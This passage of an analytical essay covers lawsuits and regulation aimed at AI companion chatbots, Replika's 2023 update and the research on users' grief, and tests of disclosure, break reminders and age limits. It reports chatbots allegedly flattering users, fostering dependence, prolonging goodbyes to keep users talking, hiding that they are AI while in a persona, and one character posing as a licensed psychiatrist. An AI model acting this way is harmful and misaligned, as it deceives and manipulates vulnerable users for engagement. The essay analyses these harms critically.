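Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders the day after the settlement filing, alleging that the company's characters were "designed to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The evidence in the public version of the complaint is mostly marketing, press reports, the families' lawsuits and an assessment by Common Sense Media. The complaint also quotes Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, saying in 2023 that he wanted to launch "as fast as we can", which suggests haste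 more than a plan to make users dependent. Parts of the public version are blacked out, so the state may have stronger evidence from inside the company.

Kentucky also has a legal reason to blame the design. Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, and users wrote many of Character.AI's characters. The state argues that the law doesn't apply because the company built and trained the model that writes the replies. A plaintiff in this position will describe harmful behaviour as a design choice wherever possible, including behaviour the model may have picked up in training without anyone intending it.

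Figures in the complaint suggest that use of Character.AI is very uneven. The app had over 20 million monthly users, who spent more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting, or about 100 minutes each. That is just over three minutes a day, but the company's chief executive had put the average at 80. Both averages can be right if the second covers only people who use the app on a given day. About 830,000 people would then use it each day (2 billion ÷ 30 ÷ 80), a small fraction of the monthly total.

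Character.AI said it was reviewing the allegations. According to LegalReader, it also said that it had gone much further than the law requires by removing open-ended chat for under-18s. Kentucky had already argued that children can enter a false birth date and that the company could reverse a voluntary change at any time. The case appears to be unresolved.

Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI's developer is about chatbots allegedly posing as medical professionals, not about user engagement. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) describes how a state investigator told a character called Emilie, a "doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad, empty and unmotivated. Emilie offered to schedule an assessment, said she could prescribe medication and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The state accuses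 the company of practising medicine without a licence and wants a court to end the practice, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Alleging AI Chatbot Unlawfully Presented Itself as Licensed*.

Character.AI had announced in December 2024 that it would strengthen its warnings not to rely on such characters for professional advice, but it didn't ban the characters. No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's request. The exchange with Emilie is a clear example of deception that could make someone trust a chatbot's advice without having any bond with it, but it doesn't show whether real users believed her.

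### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of acting as a "fake friend" to users.

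These allegations closely match the theory of companion influence, in which agreeable design leads to trust and trust leads to harm. But nobody profits from a user's delusion or from bad medical advice, so the alleged harms would be by-products of the design, not its purpose. The suits are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the states share counsel and large passages of the suits are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

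OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI didn't explain in this reply why ChatGPT was so agreeable. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, the company blamed a reward based on users' ratings, combined with other changes.

Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, goes further and alleges that the company designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic. According to PPC Land, the state's complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The ratio alone doesn't establish sycophancy, because "yes" may often have been the right answer.

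In June, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on its advertising, on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. If staff knew that a version of the chatbot encouraged dependence and released it because people used it more, those documents might show it.

### Replika's 2023 update

Sudden changes to a companion app are better evidence of attachment than individual cases, because they affect many people at once. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted back began answering "let's change the subject".

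The update was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes people's circumstances much as an experiment would. Users' sadness didn't prompt the regulator to act, so it can't have caused the update. This avoids the problem of reverse causation, which makes surveys hard to interpret.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023, using two AI models to sort them by tone and emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 afterwards. Much of that increase came from people posting more overall, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38%. That share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

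To check that "sad" posts were about loss, two of the researchers read 100 of them. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it. The team also searched for phrases associated with poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", and found them in 4 posts (0.13%) before the update and 63 (0.65%) after. They measured devaluation, meaning that users valued the product less, partly by counting posts that mentioned a refund, which rose from 3 to 321.

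Many users were clearly hurt, but the posts can't show what proportion. People who were upset had more reason to post, and those who weren't bothered by the change probably didn't. Some posters were also angry at losing something they had paid for.

A separate survey of 120 Replika users tried to distinguish grief from annoyance. Participants imagined that their companion, a pet, their favourite app and several other things had ceased to exist. They first rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, so that they wouldn't express irritation through the later questions about grief. They then rated two statements from 0 to 100: that they would mourn the loss, and that life would have less meaning. They expected to be about equally disappointed at losing the app and the companion (75 in both cases), but to mourn the companion significantly more. This suggests that the questions about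 grief measure something other than dissatisfaction with a product.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran two experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. The first had 320 participants after exclusions and the second 302.

| Imagined update | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to return to the old version | 16 |
| The companion becomes cold and rejects the user | 51 |
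| The same, with an option to return to the old version | 39 |
| Second experiment: no change | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | 21 |
| The companion can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds at once | 40 |

Participants agreed that the last version was technically more capable, but they still expected to mourn the old one because they would miss a relationship with a particular character. The option to go back reduced this mourning but didn't remove it. Replika gave existing users that option in March 2023, when it restored erotic role-play for anyone who had joined before February. However, participants only imagined these changes, and people often misjudge how a loss will feel.

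Grief also doesn't show that a relationship was bad for someone, since people grieve for good ones. The Replika update shows that a company can hurt its users by changing a product, even when it does so to satisfy a regulator trying to protect children.

### GPT-4o and Character.AI

OpenAI caused a similar reaction with a product it had never sold as a companion. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

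Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people. The share was higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, because most people used the free version, which no longer offered it. But some people wanted GPT-4o back because they preferred its writing style or had built their work around it, not because they were attached to it. It is hard to separate these complaints from grief without a survey like the one on Replika.

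The protest also shows how users' attachment can limit a company's choices. OpenAI had already had to make GPT-4o less flattering, and some users valued its warmth enough to campaign for its return. A company that tries to replace an agreeable model with a more restrained one may face protests from the people most attached to the old model.

Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy, so its users could lose their companions, although the company said the service would keep running (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). No study appears to have measured how users reacted. Researchers could compare users' posts from before and after the filing, as with Replika, but fearing the loss of a companion may feel quite different from finding it changed.

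Some younger users have already lost access to their companions. Nolan reports that when Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, even lawyers for families suing the company worried about the effect of a sudden cut-off on children who had become dependent. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) cites press reports that a group of Chinese women suffered psychologically when a "boyfriend app" shut down abruptly in 2023.

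### Users who say a companion helped, and one who spent $10,000

In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the AI companion Replika. About 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

These accounts deserve the same weight as the families' and have similar limits. The users know that they felt better, but not whether they would have recovered anyway or found help from someone else. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, and was less likely to reach people who had felt worse and deleted the app. Comparing the 3% with the number of lawsuits can't show whether companions prevent more deaths than they cause, because neither figure includes every relevant case.

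There is even less evidence of heavy spending. Figueroa cites a BBC report in which a wife discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend through in-app purchases. This single anonymous account doesn't establish whether he regretted the spending or how common such sums are. How much a user can spend depends partly on how the company charges, because a subscription limits spending and in-app purchases may not. Setzer, who wrote that he couldn't go a day without his companion, paid Character.AI $9.99 a month, and Replika has sold lifetime subscriptions for $299.99.

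## Laws and design changes, and whether they work

Lawmakers and companies have tried several ways to limit the influence of AI companions. They can tell users that a chatbot isn't human, label advertising, restrict manipulative design, bar children from using companions, limit what companies do with people's conversations, or train models to encourage less attachment. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people who use companions.

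### What counts as a companion in law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers any AI system that talks in a human-like way and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) enacted the state's AI companion rules as Article 47 of the General Business Law. They cover systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life.

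California's SB 243 covers chatbots based on what they can do, while New York's law depends on what their makers designed them to do. ChatGPT can meet some people's social needs, so SB 243 plausibly covers it. The California law exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns that SB 243 may affect chatbots whose makers never intended them for purely social use. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI has a better argument there that ChatGPT is exempt. A companion maker might also avoid the New York law by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions.

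China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or services that answer factual questions. The European Union has no law specifically on companions, but its AI Act applies to them.

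These definitions matter because most adults who turn to AI for company use general-purpose assistants.

| | California | New York | China | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | July 2026 | February 2025 (manipulation), August 2026 (disclosure) |
| Notice that it is an AI | If users would otherwise be misled; always for known minors | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users | All users, unless it is obvious |
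| Break reminders | Known minors, every three hours | None | Users who show signs of dependence, every two hours | None |
| Self-harm | Protocol required | Protocol required | Provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | No specific rule |
| Manipulation or dependence | No rule | No rule | Banned | Banned if significant harm is likely |
| Advertising | No rule | No rule | Only through the ban on manipulation | Only through the ban on manipulation |
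| Political influence | No rule | No rule | Content must follow state ideology | Only through the ban on manipulation |

The two American laws deal mainly with self-harm, minors and disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of SB 243, describes the law's aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the only manipulative tactic it bans is telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

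Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the differences between the American laws and a draft of China's rules to different ideas about users. American lawmakers let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and try to protect their relationships with other people. The final Chinese rules forbid providers from catering to users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. They also forbid content that violates "socialist core values", so they restrict commercial manipulation while requiring companions to follow the government's line.

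The European ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones that distort people's behaviour. It also covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but doesn't list loneliness. The company need not have intended the distortion. But if a chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings, it is unclear whether a court would call the technique purposeful.

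Penalties vary widely. Californians can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. The largest fine under China's rules is about $30,000, which Character.AI made in about four hours during its best month. Chinese regulators can also order a provider to shut the service down.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

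Telling users that a chatbot isn't human is the most common remedy, but it doesn't seem to make the chatbot less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The experiment ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

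People noticed the label, since 97.8% of them recalled it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI whether or not they had seen the label. Someone who downloads an AI girlfriend app probably knows this too.

Reminding lonely users that a chatbot isn't human might harm them, according to a February 2026 opinion paper by researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and grow more attached. It could also make isolated people feel more alone, because their one source of support isn't a person. In the worst case, the researchers warn, a suicidal user might want to die in order to join the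 chatbot.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo didn't test reminders, and some evidence contradicts the first part of their argument. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people disclosed slightly more to a chatbot introduced as human, even though they knew it was an AI. This suggests that a reminder could reduce disclosure a little. But a notice that someone has seen every day for a year may not have the same effect as a chatbot's introduction.

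The researchers think a reminder is riskier when someone is distressed than during a chat about films. New York's schedule doesn't account for this, because the reminder is due every three hours whatever the user is talking about.

The notices may also address the wrong belief, because someone can know that a character is software and still think that it suffers. Sewell Setzer wrote that he and his favourite character both became depressed when they were apart. A notice that the companion doesn't miss anyone might do more to relieve users' guilt about being away, but nobody appears to have tested one.

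A companion's character can also contradict a notice that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. They did so less often when playing a role, especially when the character description was long. Some models disclosed it more often when instructed to always do so, but the instruction made almost no difference in voice conversations with models from Hume, a voice-AI company. Companions usually have a detailed persona and often a voice, so a company can't rely on such an instruction without testing it.

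### Disclosing who wants what

Telling people about the chatbot's purpose worked much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. This group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier.

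In the e-book experiment, by contrast, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely changed people's choices. The results may differ because participants in the policy experiment learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, which is more alarming than an ordinary advertisement. People may also care more about a policy than about which free book they get.

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose has weaknesses too. People may stop noticing a disclosure they see every day, and a company that isn't audited could misstate its aims. Companies also have little reason to disclose voluntarily, since people who saw the instructions rated the chatbot as colder and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

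Some commercial influence is hard to label. Qiu and Mei (2026) distinguish four kinds in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. For example, a company that wants to sell sleeping pills through a companion could have it name a brand, describe insomnia as something people usually treat with pills, steer the user towards a shopping page, or encourage them over months to buy something whenever they feel low. A "Sponsored" label works well beside a brand name, but there is no obvious place to put one when the companion has gradually encouraged a buying habit.

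Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence as the difference it makes to the chance that someone chooses a product:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c).

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences and c is the situation. The first term is the chance that the user chooses the product when the company intervenes in what the model writes (π), and the second is the chance when it doesn't. In the e-book experiment, the first term was 0.612 and the second 0.20, so the influence was 0.412. Outsiders rarely know the second term for a real companion, because they would need to run the same model without the company's commercial instructions.

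Figueroa proposes a simpler rule that would ban undisclosed promotion from conversations people reasonably see as personal, even in apps they already pay for. Regulators could check for promotion more easily than they could measure its effect. The ban would still have to cover companions that promote their own maker's upgrades, even though no outside advertiser pays for that promotion.

### Goodbyes and breaks

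China's rules require providers to end a session promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid them from continuing the conversation to keep the user there. This would presumably rule out replying, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." The rule has better experimental support than most of these remedies, because in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, that reply prolonged conversations far more than a neutral goodbye did.

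However, an exit rule doesn't apply until the user asks to go, and a companion can prolong the conversation before then. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a man who told his companion that talking had made him feel better. The conversation could have ended naturally there, but the companion asked whether he felt "a soft warmth, or just relief" and said it had all the time in the world for him.

Break reminders have less support, and many users will never see one. Character.AI's users spend an average of 80 to 120 minutes a day on the app, depending on the source, so a typical user wouldn't reach the three hours that trigger a reminder under California's law, even if they did all their chatting in one sitting. A teenager who chatted for seven hours without stopping would get two reminders. The law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether the three hours start over when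 someone closes the app for a short break.

No published trial appears to have tested break reminders in a companion app. The nearest evidence comes from phones. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) reports that participants used their phones for about 41 hours and 27 minutes in an ordinary week. When notifications showed them how much they were using their apps, this fell by 6%, or about two and a half hours. After the notifications stopped, it rose to an hour above the original level. So reminders may work only while they continue. They may also work less well in companion apps, where the companion can ask the user to stay.

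Stronger interruptions have drawbacks. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) review research in which time limits, lockouts and similar obstacles reduced mindless scrolling on social media but annoyed people. They then tested six obstacles on 24 people using a chatbot for writing. One showed each reply for only 15 seconds at a time. All six made the work slower and more demanding. Chen and Gero had already dropped long lockouts because these seemed punitive in a conversation, and lockouts might seem more so to someone who is upset.

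### Age limits

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat from 25 November 2025. However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age restrictions as weakly enforced, because children can sign up with a false age. The evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal. Earlier modes for minors on Chinese apps were also often a formality with no identity check, according to press investigations cited in a state-media commentary, Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*.

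China now bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services. Parents must be able to block characters and limit spending.

App-store ratings are a poor substitute for age checks. Rijo cites an analysis by Deepsee.io, an advertising-quality firm, that found 60% of 4,346 companion apps had ratings that allowed minors to download them. Of 306 apps available in both main stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on Apple's App Store.

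Stricter checks may not keep children out either. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), children described uneven enforcement of a social media ban whose checks included estimating age from a selfie. One child had given TikTok their real age and "wasn't affected at all". Some platforms let children watch videos without an account. A companion app would be harder to offer that way because it has to remember its users.

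Age checks also affect adults, who may have to show an ID or their face to the company that stores their private conversations. If that company goes bankrupt, as Character.AI did, someone else may end up with those records.

Even a perfectly enforced ban might not make children better off. No study appears to have measured how Character.AI's former under-age users have fared. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines accounts of teenagers' heavy reliance on companions. One teenager described the chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner who "never ask for anything in return", and others turned to a chatbot when no human support was available. But some felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or starting relationships offline, and a ban would take away that guilt along with the comfort.

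American lawmakers are still concentrating on children. New York's legislature passed another bill in June 2026, which needed the governor's signature to become law. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes it as a ban on companions for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The heading of the bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, describes a narrower ban on unsafe features.

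The US House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package left out a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), which senators considered essential. A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, some of them on chatbots and addictive design (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A separate bill from Senators Kim and Husted would ban chatbots from romantic interactions with children, News 12 reported in July. These proposals would do little to protect adults whose companions recommend sponsored products. The European Commission consulted in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that could restrict manipulative and addictive design for adults as well as children.

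Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification and blanket bans. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose argues that lawmakers are copying measures that failed on social media, and that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting rules. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, but parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't know about the app.

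### What companies may do with conversations

Neither American companion law restricts how a company uses what people tell its chatbot, although general privacy laws may. China's rules require a provider to get explicit consent before sharing conversations with a third party, unless another law allows the sharing. The provider must also get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information, and let users copy and delete their chat histories.

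Rules like these would have given Character.AI's users a stronger claim to be asked before the sale, though a court might not treat the sale of a whole business as sharing data. The rules would probably do less to prevent persuasion, because personal details made models only slightly more persuasive in the large British experiment on political views. A companion without those details could be almost as persuasive.

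### Training models to keep their distance

Companies can also change what the model says. In October 2025, OpenAI said an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of acceptable replies from 50% to 97% in difficult test conversations with emotionally reliant users. OpenAI decided what counted as acceptable and used automated graders. The result doesn't show whether anyone became less dependent.

A year later, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values. They include human agency and care, but the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the Spec treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of their intent. These values can conflict in a companion. If a man asks ChatGPT to act as a devoted girlfriend and text him whenever he feels low, following his instructions may make him more dependent. Publishing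 the standard at least lets outsiders test whether the models meet it, perhaps with a benchmark like the one Kaffee and colleagues built.

The British steering-vector trial is the best available test of a more distant model, though its researchers adjusted the model's manner and didn't teach it to set boundaries. People became less attached to the colder versions, but their emotional and social health was no better, and some felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest one. A model could set a clear boundary while staying kind, for example by encouraging someone to ring a friend. The wellness app Flourish does this, but nobody has tested that feature separately.

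### Adults who want a companion

The objection that these rules are paternalistic is much stronger for some than for others. Adults can still buy a product after a companion discloses that it earns a commission, and they can still keep chatting if the companion is barred from arguing when they try to leave. But China's ban on "excessively catering to users" could prevent adults from having the doting companion they asked for, and the phrase is vague enough that a cautious company might remove affection altogether.

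That would matter most to people with few alternatives. A housebound widow may know that her companion is an AI and still prefer an evening with it to an evening alone. Replika's users grieved when the company removed erotic role-play in response to a regulator, and a new law could cause a similar loss on a larger scale. Companies could reduce the harm by phasing in changes or letting existing users keep their companions for a time. China's rules require advance notice when a service closes, but not when an update changes a companion's personality.
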